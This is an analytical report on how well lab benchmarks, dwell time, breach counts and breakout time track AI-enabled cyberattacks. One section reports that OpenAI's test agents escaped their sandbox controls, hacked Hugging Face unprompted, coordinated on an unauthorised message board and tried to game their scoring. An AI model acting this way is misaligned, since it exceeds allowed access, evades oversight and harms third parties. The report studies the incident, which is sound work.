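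Three of the set-ups also have success rates on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, so they allow a direct comparison with a laboratory test.

| Set-up | Success on Cybench | Score on the live network | Rank among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 | 7th |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 | 15th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent | 35% | 23.6 | 14th |

With the same model, the ARTEMIS scaffold and the simpler CyAgent scaffold had almost the same success on puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high on the real network. Persistence probably explains much of this gap, since CyAgent stopped after less than two hours while ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten. Short puzzles barely test the ability to work through thousands of machines and keep track of progress. Of the two models run in CyAgent, the one with the higher puzzle score did slightly worse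 on the network, but each had only one run, so the difference could easily be chance.

The study is good evidence that puzzle scores are a poor way to rank set-ups for use on real networks. It also shows that by late 2025 an AI agent could find serious flaws in a large, working network about as well as a skilled professional. Lin and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old, so their rankings are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

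The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results do not show that the agents could have succeeded against a university that was trying to stop them. The agents' task was also to find flaws rather than to reach a particular target. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get deeper into the network, while the AI agent ARTEMIS usually reported a flaw and moved on. In one case, it reported a minor problem on a system but missed a much more serious one because exploiting it required a graphical interface. Eighty percent of the professionals found the more serious problem.

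The study's cost figures are its closest link to the argument about bottlenecks. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. It beat half of the professionals, but only 55 percent of its findings were valid. An attacker would need someone to sort the real flaws from the false ones, which would offset part of the saving.

### The Hugging Face breach

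In July 2026, an accident came close to an experiment that no university or company would agree to, an unannounced attack by an AI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet during internal hacking tests, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main driver was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

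METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days and that nobody had asked the agents to carry out. The agents coordinated it on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in his summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board. They found a way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

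Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives Hugging Face's own timeline. The first action the company could recover dates from 9 July. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July and had taken about 17,600 actions by the time Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the company's technical account, judged the attack very sophisticated. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

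The breach is the most direct evidence that laboratory ability can carry over. The agents had to get in from outside the company, a stage the Zero Energy results do not cover. The target was a working business with its own defences, and the agents kept up the effort for days.

A failed laboratory test also seems to be a poor reason for reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, yet a research model of similar scale led an intrusion into a real company. The research model may have been more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents sharing discoveries over several days can also do more than one agent in a single run, an advantage that tests of individual models would not have revealed.

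A breach that comes to light because it succeeded cannot give a success rate, since that also requires a count of the failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents reached outside systems besides Hugging Face's. The conditions were also unusually favourable to the agents. Few attackers have an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and the computing power to run over a thousand agents. The agents were after a better test score, while an extortionist or a spy would still have had to steal something valuable and avoid being caught.

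The breach is therefore evidence that AI agents with these resources can enter a real, defended organisation, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed or how soon ordinary attackers could do the same.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activities that led up to the breach to May and the core of the attack to 8 July, at least five weeks later. Axios reports that during that time OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The signs were in the agents' behavior during tests, which a table of scores would not record. Because nobody acted on these warnings, the usable lead time was zero.

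### Errors in both directions

The evidence about whole networks differs in how closely the conditions resembled a real attack.

| Evidence | Network | Defence during the attack | Where the AI started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Simulated | Automated protection only | Effectively inside, because of a configuration error |
| Balassone and colleagues | Simulated | AI defender with a head start | At the network's outer edge |
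| Lin and colleagues | Real university | Staff who let suspicious actions through | With a student's account |
| Hugging Face breach | Real company | The company's normal defences | Outside |

Only the Hugging Face breach involved a real network with real defences and an attack that started from outside, and it is a single uncontrolled event. The controlled studies are easier to interpret, but each removes an obstacle that an attacker would face. A model's score on a range without a security team is likely to overstate what it could do to a company with a good one. Irregular's flat evasion results support this, as does *Synthetic APTs*, in which the AI attackers made little effort to hide their scanning and password guessing.

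Other omissions make the scores too low. Most tests leave the model to work alone, while an attacker can steer it. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed and professionals had found. It then found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it had more trouble knowing where to look than exploiting what it found. A moderately skilled person could supply that direction. The software used to run a model can also affect whether it refuses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused to take part in the university test, but ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same underlying model.

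Many organisations are also easier to break into than a range like Zero Energy, whose reviewers had found no way through. The university had monthly vulnerability scans and strict rules on updates, but within about ten hours of work all ten professionals had found at least one flaw that gave them control of a system. Smaller organisations with no security staff are probably even less secure, so a model's failure on a hardened range is almost no evidence that they are safe.

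A low success rate can also understate the threat when attempts are cheap. Suppose a criminal runs an agent against 200 organisations and breaks into a hypothetical 5 percent of them. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for 16 hours. At that price per attempt, the campaign would cost about $58,000, or $5,800 for each of the ten intrusions. The criminal can tolerate defenders catching the other 190 attempts, but weak evasion is a much greater obstacle for a spy who wants the secrets of one particular company.

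## What do dwell time and breach statistics measure, and how late do they arrive?

Laboratory scores can overpredict or underpredict attacks, so people check them against records of real intrusions. Two annual reports are especially well known. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, publishes the median dwell time of the intrusions it investigates. Verizon, the US telecoms company, publishes counts and breakdowns of data breaches.

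### How Mandiant computes dwell time

When an organisation calls in Mandiant after an intrusion, investigators count the days from the earliest sign of the intruder they can find until detection. Mandiant publishes the median of these dwell times. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations of targeted attacks between 1 January and 31 December 2025.

The victims in this sample are organisations that learned of an intrusion and hired a specialist firm to investigate, so the sample is not random and probably includes too few small businesses.

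The series goes back about fifteen years. The earlier figures below are Mandiant's, as reported in RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, Bisson (2018), Google Cloud (2022) and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Period | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| First report, 2011 | 416 days |
| Report of 2018 | 101 days |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 days |
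| 2022 | 16 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

The periods differ in length (one lasted fifteen months), but that cannot explain a fall from 416 days to 11. TechTarget's *News brief* attributes the fall to organisations getting better at monitoring their systems and to more attackers turning to crimes such as ransomware, which victims discover quickly because the attacker demands payment.

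The growth of ransomware lowers dwell time even if defenders have not improved. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Dwell time in such a case is how long the attackers took to finish. If AI helped a gang finish in two days instead of four, dwell time would halve, just as it would if defenders had caught the gang two days sooner.

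Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims detected the intrusion themselves 52 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in 2024. An outside organisation alerted them in 34 percent of cases and the attackers in 14 percent. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the median dwell time was about 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. More internal detection should therefore have lowered the overall median. It rose by three days, so other changes must have outweighed the improvement.

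### Why the median can rise while attacks speed up

Mandiant thinks the rise probably reflects the number of cases involving espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both kinds of intruder try to stay hidden as long as possible, and both had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, double their share in 2024, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent.

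A change like this in the mix of cases can raise the median even if criminals are getting faster. Suppose investigators handle nine intrusions in a year, with dwell times of 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 20, 60, 120 and 150 days. The median is the fifth value, 11 days. If the five shortest intrusions then took half as long, the median would fall to 5.5 days. But if investigators also found two more spies, who had been in their victims' networks for 130 and 140 days, the median of the eleven cases would be 20 days.

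The median has nearly doubled to 20 days, although five attackers became twice as fast and none became slower. It would have been 20 days without the speed-up too, because the middle case is now one of the longer attacks, and making the short attacks faster doesn't change it.

Median dwell time can also rise because defenders find more old intrusions. When it rose from 99 to 101 days in the 2018 report, Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, said investigators had uncovered more old intrusions, some active for several hundred days. In remarks quoted by Bisson, he called this a positive development that nevertheless "increases the dwell time statistic". On its own, a rise in the median doesn't show whether intruders are hiding better or defenders are detecting more.

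Separate figures for each kind of attacker are more useful, as is the spread of dwell times. In 2025 the share of intrusions discovered within a week fell only slightly, while the share lasting between a week and six months grew. Mandiant's explanation fits this pattern better than a general slowdown in detection does.

### Intrusions that nobody has found yet

Investigators can calculate a dwell time only after someone detects the intruder. The median excludes a spy who is still undetected, however long they have been in the network, so the best-hidden intrusions take longest to reach the statistics.

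Suppose a spy enters a company's network on 17 October 2026 and the company finds them after 122 days, the median for espionage, on 16 February 2027. Mandiant would then count the investigation among its 2027 cases, which it will publish in spring 2028 if it keeps to its present schedule, about 17 months after the break-in. If a ransomware gang entered on the same day and announced itself two weeks later, its case could appear in the spring 2027 report, a year earlier.

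An organisation that waited for the 2028 figure and then needed 90 days to improve its monitoring would be ready in the summer of 2028. It might still stop later intrusions of the same kind, but the first intruders would have had more than a year and a half to do damage.

The year-end cut-off also distorts the first figures on any new kind of attack. If a new stealthy technique came into use on 17 October, the dwell time statistics for 2026 could include only intrusions that victims found within 75 days, even if such intrusions usually lasted a year. The technique would look much less stealthy than it was until later reports added the longer cases.

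Investigators may also be unable to date the start of a long intrusion. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor that intruders install on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how such an intruder got in may be gone before anyone looks for it. Some hacking groups also wipe logs. If the earliest surviving evidence dates from months after the intruder entered, the recorded dwell time will be too short.

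### What Verizon counts, and when

Verizon's sample is much broader than Mandiant's. Almost a hundred organisations contribute data, including law-enforcement agencies, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It counts as a breach only if someone unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data.

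All of these incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) explains that the company spends the months before publication obtaining contributors' data, anonymising and combining it, analysing it and writing the report. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), dates publication to 19 May 2026. Mandiant was quicker, publishing on 23 March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports* (2026).

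| Report | Period covered | Published | Age of the data on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Investigations in January–December 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 82 to 446 days |
| Verizon | Incidents in November 2024–October 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 200 to 564 days |

The ages of Mandiant's data are counted from the date of the investigation, so the intrusions may have begun much earlier. If Verizon's incidents were spread evenly over the year, the average one was 382 days old when the report came out. The data keep ageing until the next edition replaces them, and by May 2027 the most recent incident in Verizon's 2026 edition will be more than 18 months old.

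AI models have changed a great deal in less time than that. Verizon notes that its data predate the latest frontier models, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than five months after the collection period closed. If attackers began using similarly capable models that month, their attacks would first appear in the Verizon report due around May 2027. The data in that report would end just two months after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

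An increase in Verizon's totals is also weak evidence of an increase in breaches. The previous edition covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International (2025), so the number of recorded breaches grew by about 80 percent in a year. But Verizon had also recruited more contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware groups and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. The true number of breaches may well have risen, but these two totals don't show by how much.

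Percentages are less sensitive to sample size, but they can change when the categories do. The share of breaches that began with stolen or misused login details fell from 22 to 13 percent. In the same edition, Verizon began to count pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, as a separate way in. Without that addition the share would have been 16 percent, so reclassification caused a third of the apparent fall.

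Verizon puts its margin of error for breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. It does not cover bias in which breaches reach Verizon, and the company acknowledges several sources of such bias. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the data than classified ones, and ransomware may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. Computer Weekly adds that the data skew towards North America.

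### Breaches that never reach the statistics

Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist, explains in an appendix to the Verizon report how easily readers can misinterpret its percentages. Verizon found ransomware in 48 percent of breaches, but this figure covers only attacks that succeeded, were noticed, and came to a contributor's attention with enough usable detail. It does not mean that an organisation has a 48 percent chance of a ransomware attack.

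Unreported breaches make the totals too low. They can also distort the trend, because the proportion that goes unreported differs between kinds of attack and the mix of attacks can change. Ransomware groups often publicise their victims to put pressure on them, so researchers can count attacks that the victims never reported, but spies have strong reasons to keep theirs secret.

Suppose there are 100 extortion breaches and 100 espionage breaches in a year, and the statistics include 60 of the extortion breaches and 10 of the espionage breaches, for a recorded total of 70. If espionage breaches then doubled, the recorded total would rise by only 14 percent, to 80, while the actual total would rise by 50 percent. If extortion breaches doubled instead, the recorded total would rise to 130.

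Verizon's figures also leave out attacks that failed or that defenders blocked. Attackers learning to use a new tool probably fail often at first, so AI could multiply attempted intrusions for months without affecting breach counts. A warning would be most useful during those months.

### Breakout time and hand-offs between criminals

Some security companies measure shorter intervals within an attack. One of them, CrowdStrike, introduced breakout time in 2018 as a benchmark for how quickly defenders have to respond. It is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to a second machine. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the averages from CrowdStrike's annual reports. The average was 1 hour and 58 minutes in the 2018 report, 48 minutes in the 2025 report and 29 minutes in the 2026 report, which covers financially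 motivated attacks in 2025. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

ReliaQuest, another security company, found a similar change. TechTarget reports that ReliaQuest's average time for criminals to move to another machine fell by 29 percent in 2025, to 34 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes the year before. Two companies with different customers are unlikely to get such similar results by chance, so criminals probably became faster, whether or not AI was the reason.

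Average breakout time can mislead because it excludes intruders whom defenders remove before they reach a second machine. Suppose four intruders would reach a second machine after 10, 30, 60 and 100 minutes, an average of 50. If defenders learned to remove everyone within 45 minutes, only the two fastest would reach it, and the average would drop to 20 minutes, making attacks look faster even though only the defence had improved.

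Figures for breakout time, which is measured in minutes, also arrive late. CrowdStrike publishes the average once a year, so a security team reading it in late 2026 was still looking at attacks from 2025. The average can help the team decide how fast to respond, but it gives little warning of a change in the threat.

The hand-off time has fallen much further. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which might deploy ransomware. According to Mandiant, the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often works directly with the second group and installs that group's preferred malware during the break-in.

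The fall is therefore evidence of closer cooperation between criminals, and it could have happened without anyone becoming a better hacker. It also concerns a minority of attacks, since Help Net Security reports that this division of labour appeared in 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2022.

A second group that receives access within 22 seconds of a break-in may not start work until much later. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the earliest hands-on activity by the group that later deployed ransomware. Defenders who treated the first infection as urgent would have had over an hour to isolate the machine. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to give routine malware alerts high priority.

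### Why CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time

CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within 10 and fix it within 60. At the average breakout time in its 2018 report, a team that took the full 60 minutes would have finished almost an hour before the intruder moved to other systems, but at the 2025 average it would have finished half an hour too late. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on tracking attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

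At CrowdStrike's conference in September 2026, its chief executive, George Kurtz, said breakout time was over, and its president, Michael Sentonas, said there was "no gap left to measure". SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026) says breakout time has effectively hit zero. None of these statements came with a new average, and CrowdStrike was using the conference to launch products for defending against AI agents. The gap may have become too short for a human team to respond, but it can still be measured: in one of the agentic attacks CrowdStrike described in October, the agent needed 17 minutes to extract login secrets from a central server after changing tactics.

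A better reason to give up breakout time is that it was designed for an intruder who moves from one machine to the next. Sentonas says in a statement from CrowdStrike (2026) that AI agents already attack several systems at the same time. If a human intruder and a group of agents each reached a second machine after ten minutes, their breakout times would be identical, even if an hour later the human controlled three machines and the agents controlled fifty.

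Hand-off times would also lose their meaning if an agent could both break into a network and carry out the rest of the attack, because the criminal running it would need no partner and there would be no hand-off to time. The median would then cover only attacks in which criminals still divide the work. It could stay at 22 seconds without reflecting the most important change, the shift to agents that carry out whole attacks.

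Dwell time is counted in days, which is too coarse for attacks that take minutes. Columbus reports that in July 2026 an AI agent completed a full attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. A decoy is much easier to attack than a defended company. But if agents could work at near that speed in a real network, a victim that detected the intrusion on the same day would record a very short dwell time and might still have lost its data.

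Dwell time also stops at detection, when the intruder may still be at work. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, published the timings of an attack in September 2026 that AI agents had largely carried out. It detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding, and needed another nine hours to contain the intrusion. Dwell time would therefore have measured only about 1 percent of the time from the start of the attack to its containment. A company with a permanent security team should respond faster, because the institute's volunteers had to assemble in person.

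Timing each stage of the response separately, as the institute did, is one possible replacement for breakout time. It helps an organisation see where its response is slow, but it measures that organisation's defences rather than what attackers in general can do.

Another possible indicator is the number of commands an attacker issues per hour, which Meyers puts at about 1,500 for AI agents and dozens for people. This rate might help investigators recognise an agent, but it measures activity, not success. The agent on Amazon's decoy finished its attack in only 94 logged events, while a less capable agent could issue thousands of commands and still fail.

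Meyers says that CrowdStrike is still debating what to use instead. Published averages for breakout time go back to 2018. Unless the company can calculate past values of the replacement from old records, it will need several years of new data to show a trend.

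## Can real-world data show that AI caused a change?

Even if CrowdStrike found a measure suited to AI agents and published it daily, an increase would not show that AI caused it. A breach count validly measures breaches if the cases are real and the counting rules stay the same. It measures what AI adds only if someone can separate AI's effect from the effects of other changes, such as those in defences, alliances between criminals and the mix of cases, which can also affect dwell time.

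Bengio and colleagues assessed AI's contribution to the trends of 2024 and 2025 for each type of threat. They think AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes, and one of their sources reports a 32 percent rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025. They call AI's contribution to the theft of data and credentials limited and probably secondary, even though the same source reports an 87 percent rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. The size of an increase therefore doesn't reliably show how much AI contributed to it. They base their judgements mainly on whether AI can do the task and whether attackers have used it that way. This is good evidence that AI contributed, but not of how much.

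### Why AI's share is hard to separate out

An investigator who examines a victim's network finds commands, files and login records. A script that a model wrote can look just like one that a person wrote. A very fast stream of commands may indicate an AI agent, but nothing in the network shows whether a human intruder asked a chatbot for advice.

Firm evidence of AI use often depends on a lucky find. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, describes several. The Russian group Fancy Bear used malware with prompts for an AI model embedded in its code. Two ransomware programs shared encryption flaws typical of code from WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta show members discussing the use of ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. These cases prove that attackers use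 AI, but nobody can tell from them how many other attacks involved it. The traces may become rarer as models write cleaner code, even while AI use grows.

Even complete evidence that an attacker used AI would not show what would have happened without it. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits and scout hundreds of servers. CSIS thinks the operator achieved far more than they could have alone. That is plausible, but there is no record of the same person attacking the same agencies without AI. Without it, they might have breached only two agencies, taken longer to breach all nine, or hired a partner.

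Defenders use AI too, and their progress can hide the attackers' progress. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year and 10 percent succeed, which gives 100 breaches. The next year AI lets them make 2,000 attempts, but defenders use AI to cut the success rate to 5 percent. There are still 100 breaches, so an analyst who looked only at breaches would conclude that AI had made no difference. Organisations that had not improved their defences would have suffered twice as many breaches as before.

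Better defences can also push a security company's figures up or down, since detecting more intrusions raises the number it counts and preventing more lowers it. CrowdStrike, for example, uses AI to help its analysts sort through more than 14 million possible signs of an attack every day. The analysts' findings go back into its product, which gained more than a million new detections and potential preventions in a year.

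Each company also sees mainly its own customers. CrowdStrike (2026) states on the download page of its latest threat-hunting report that all the information comes from its proprietary intelligence. If criminals switched from CrowdStrike's customers to organisations with weaker protection, its count would fall while the total damage rose.

### An 89 percent rise and a 4 percent rise

Two figures from CrowdStrike seem to contradict each other. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an 89 percent increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. Its later *2026 Threat Hunting Report* repeats that figure but also shows that intrusions grew by only about 4 percent in the year to 30 June 2026.

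The 89 percent figure is the rise in all attacks by certain groups, whether or not they used AI in each attack. If a group used AI in one attack and carried out 99 others without it, all 100 would count. Yet in the headline of its own press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged by 89 percent. The report also found a 42 percent rise in the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before public disclosure, but the text of the release, as published by Express Computer, states that attackers exploited 42 percent of all vulnerabilities before disclosure.

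Groups that use AI may become more active for reasons other than AI. Busy groups give investigators more chances to notice AI use, so a list of known AI users will tend to include groups whose activity has recently grown, even if AI didn't help them. CrowdStrike adds that most groups that took up AI attacked more than in 2024. This suggests that the increase didn't come only from adding new groups to the list, but groups whose activity grew may still have been more likely to be listed.

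The press release names Famous Chollima, the North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, as one of the groups using AI. Its activity more than doubled in 2025. AI probably explains part of that growth, because according to CSIS these workers use it to invent personas, disguise their faces in video interviews and do three or four jobs at once. But an increase in fraudulent job applicants is weak evidence that AI has made anyone better at breaking into networks.

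The 4 percent figure covers all the intrusions CrowdStrike counted, whether or not the groups used AI, over a period that starts six months later. The two figures would be compatible even if they covered the same year and the same kind of event. Suppose there were 1,000 intrusions in the first year and 1,040 in the second.

| Intrusions by AI-enabled groups, year 1 | Same groups, year 2 (up 89%) | All other groups, year 1 | All other groups, year 2 |
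|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 85 | 955 | 955 |
| 100 | 189 | 900 | 851 |
| 300 | 567 | 700 | 473 |

In the top row, the groups that use AI account for all of the growth but only 8 percent of intrusions. In the bottom row, they have become the majority, while everyone else's activity has fallen by a third. A reader can't tell these situations apart without knowing how many attacks the 89 percent increase started from. None of them shows what the groups would have done without AI.

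The 4 percent growth is not directly comparable with the 27 percent in the previous year's report. The earlier figure covered only intrusions in which a person typed commands in the victim's network, and CrowdStrike has since added automated attacks. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) therefore warns against a simple chart of growth over several years. CrowdStrike attributes the plateau to attackers putting more effort into complex campaigns, but better prevention would produce a similar plateau, and the count alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

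A nearly flat total can also hide rapid changes in particular methods. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* reports that intrusions starting with voice phishing, in which the attacker phones an employee and often pretends to be from the IT department, rose by 134 percent between 2024 and 2025, then doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Researchers are therefore more likely to find an effect of AI in a single method than in the total.

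### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In the April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of them were researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for measuring cyber risk. They counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled" groups.

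Like CrowdStrike's 89 percent, the figure is based on classifying groups rather than attacks. Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a group they considered AI-enabled as AI-driven, without requiring evidence that the attack itself used AI.

The total of 2,811 also seems to cover only ten ransomware groups, all of which Siegel and colleagues chose for their supposed links to AI. The paper lists these groups in a table, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Without two of them, Play and Medusa, the sum is exactly 2,272. The 80.83 percent therefore appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by all ten. Such a percentage doesn't measure AI's role in ransomware, because it depends only on which groups are on the list and how active they were.

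The figure spread for months before specialists challenged it. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic was not theoretical. At the end of October, *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) collected the objections. The MIT-linked paper did not define "AI-enabled" or provide a dataset. It cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but none mentioned AI. It also described the malware Emotet as AI-powered, although the authorities had dismantled it years earlier.

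Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". Hutchins, another researcher, had tracked some of them and said they did not use AI. He said the coding rule counted any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and complained that the paper never explained how its writers knew a group used AI at all. Some of the groups had disappeared before 2023, one before the first GPT model came out.

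MIT Sloan then took the paper down. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that a note in its place said it was being updated after recent reviews. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from Church's article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. The first point may well be true, but the paper's figure did not support it, and in making the second, Siegel conceded that this use had yet to be measured.

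The critics were right about the method, but some of the groups may still have used AI. Black Basta, whose members discussed ChatGPT in the leaked chats, is one of the eight. So is Akira, which CSIS identifies with the group that CrowdStrike calls Punk Spider. CrowdStrike reports that Punk Spider used AI-generated scripts to steal login details and erase evidence. But a group's attacks are not AI-driven just because it drafts emails with ChatGPT. Many of the attacks might have happened without AI, and some probably didn't involve it.

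### Comparing what AI helps with and what it does not

Researchers can estimate AI's effect without knowing which attacks involved AI. They need two kinds of attack step that respond similarly to everything except AI, and a date when AI became much better at one of them. They then compare how much each changed after that date. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems are especially good at finding flaws in publicly available code, and that good results on tests with source code do not reliably carry over to software whose code the attacker can't see. Researchers could therefore compare open-source software with closed-source software, measuring the share of newly disclosed flaws in each that attackers exploit within a week, before and after the release of a strong model.

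An exploitation rate has to be calculated over all disclosed flaws. CrowdStrike reports that in the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it saw of flaws with public demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. This figure shows how fast attackers move when they attack, but it leaves out the flaws that nobody exploited.

Here are some invented results for the six months before and after a release.

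| Software | Exploited within a week, before | Exploited within a week, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 10% | 19% | +9 points |
| Closed-source | 8% | 12% | +4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +5 points |

Exploitation of open-source flaws rose by nine points, but exploitation of closed-source flaws also rose by four, perhaps because there were more criminals or because security companies were detecting more. If the same influences added four points to the open-source figure, the model's effect is five points, not the nine that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

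The result depends mostly on that "if". If exploitation of open-source flaws was already rising faster before the release, some of the five points continue the old trend. Researchers can check this by looking at several earlier periods and by running the same calculation for dates when no important model came out. An apparent effect on those dates would be a reason to distrust the result.

The model may also affect the comparison group. If it helped attackers with closed-source software too, and caused two of the four points there, the true effect on open-source flaws would be seven points and the estimate would be too low. Attackers might also have neglected closed-source targets because open-source ones had become easier. If this lowered the closed-source figure by two points, the true effect would be three points.

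Defenders can distort the result by finding more flaws. CSIS notes that Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. If models like it doubled the number of disclosed open-source flaws and attackers exploited none of the extra ones, the 19 percent in the table would fall to 9.5 percent. The model would then appear to have reduced exploitation, even though attackers were exploiting nearly twice as many open-source flaws as before its release.

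The release date may also be the wrong date to use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies, so few attackers could have used it that month. The release of a comparable open-weight model would be a better date, although attackers might adopt it over several months, which would make a change harder to detect.

Even if none of these problems arose, the five points could be due to chance. With 200 flaws in each of the table's four cells, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 2,000 in each, the margin is about three points, and a five-point effect would be fairly convincing. A single security company may not see enough cases, so companies have good reason to pool their data under shared definitions.

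Providers' logs record AI use, so a provider could also compare how a group's attacks changed after a ban with how attacks changed among groups that kept access. If the banned group slowed down more, AI had probably been helping it. But the group could switch to an open-weight model, and the study would then find little effect even if AI mattered a great deal. Providers may also ban groups that are unusually active at the time, and such groups would probably slow down even without a ban.

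Researchers could also compare types of attacker. CrowdStrike expects groups with moderate resources to gain most from AI, according to CSIS, because they know enough to check a model's output but lack the staff of an elite group. If these groups grew faster than elite groups after a model's release, that would fit the prediction. This would be weaker evidence than the comparison of software flaws, because hacking groups also grow and shrink with wars, arrests and government budgets.

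### Has the effect been modest, or has nobody measured it?

CSIS argues that AI's effect so far has been incremental. Attackers mostly use AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, and people still direct most operations. CrowdStrike judged that Fancy Bear's AI malware was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated, and code from criminal AI tools often contains serious errors. Sanabria (2026) adds in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter article for defenders, that criminals may not need AI to find new flaws because flaws several years old still earn them enough money.

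This is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the methods of attack, but a familiar method can still do much more damage if it becomes cheaper or works more often. CSIS itself cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI. If that held in real campaigns, AI would have made an old technique much more effective. "Incremental" therefore fairly describes how attacks have changed, but it may not describe how much harm AI has added.

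Practitioners also disagree about basic trends. Sanabria wrote in September 2026 that the use of previously unknown flaws had not yet increased, while CrowdStrike reports a 42 percent rise for 2025. They may be describing different attackers, since Sanabria was discussing opportunistic criminals and CrowdStrike's figure includes state groups. But if specialists cannot agree on whether the use of these flaws has increased, they will struggle to say how much of any increase AI caused.

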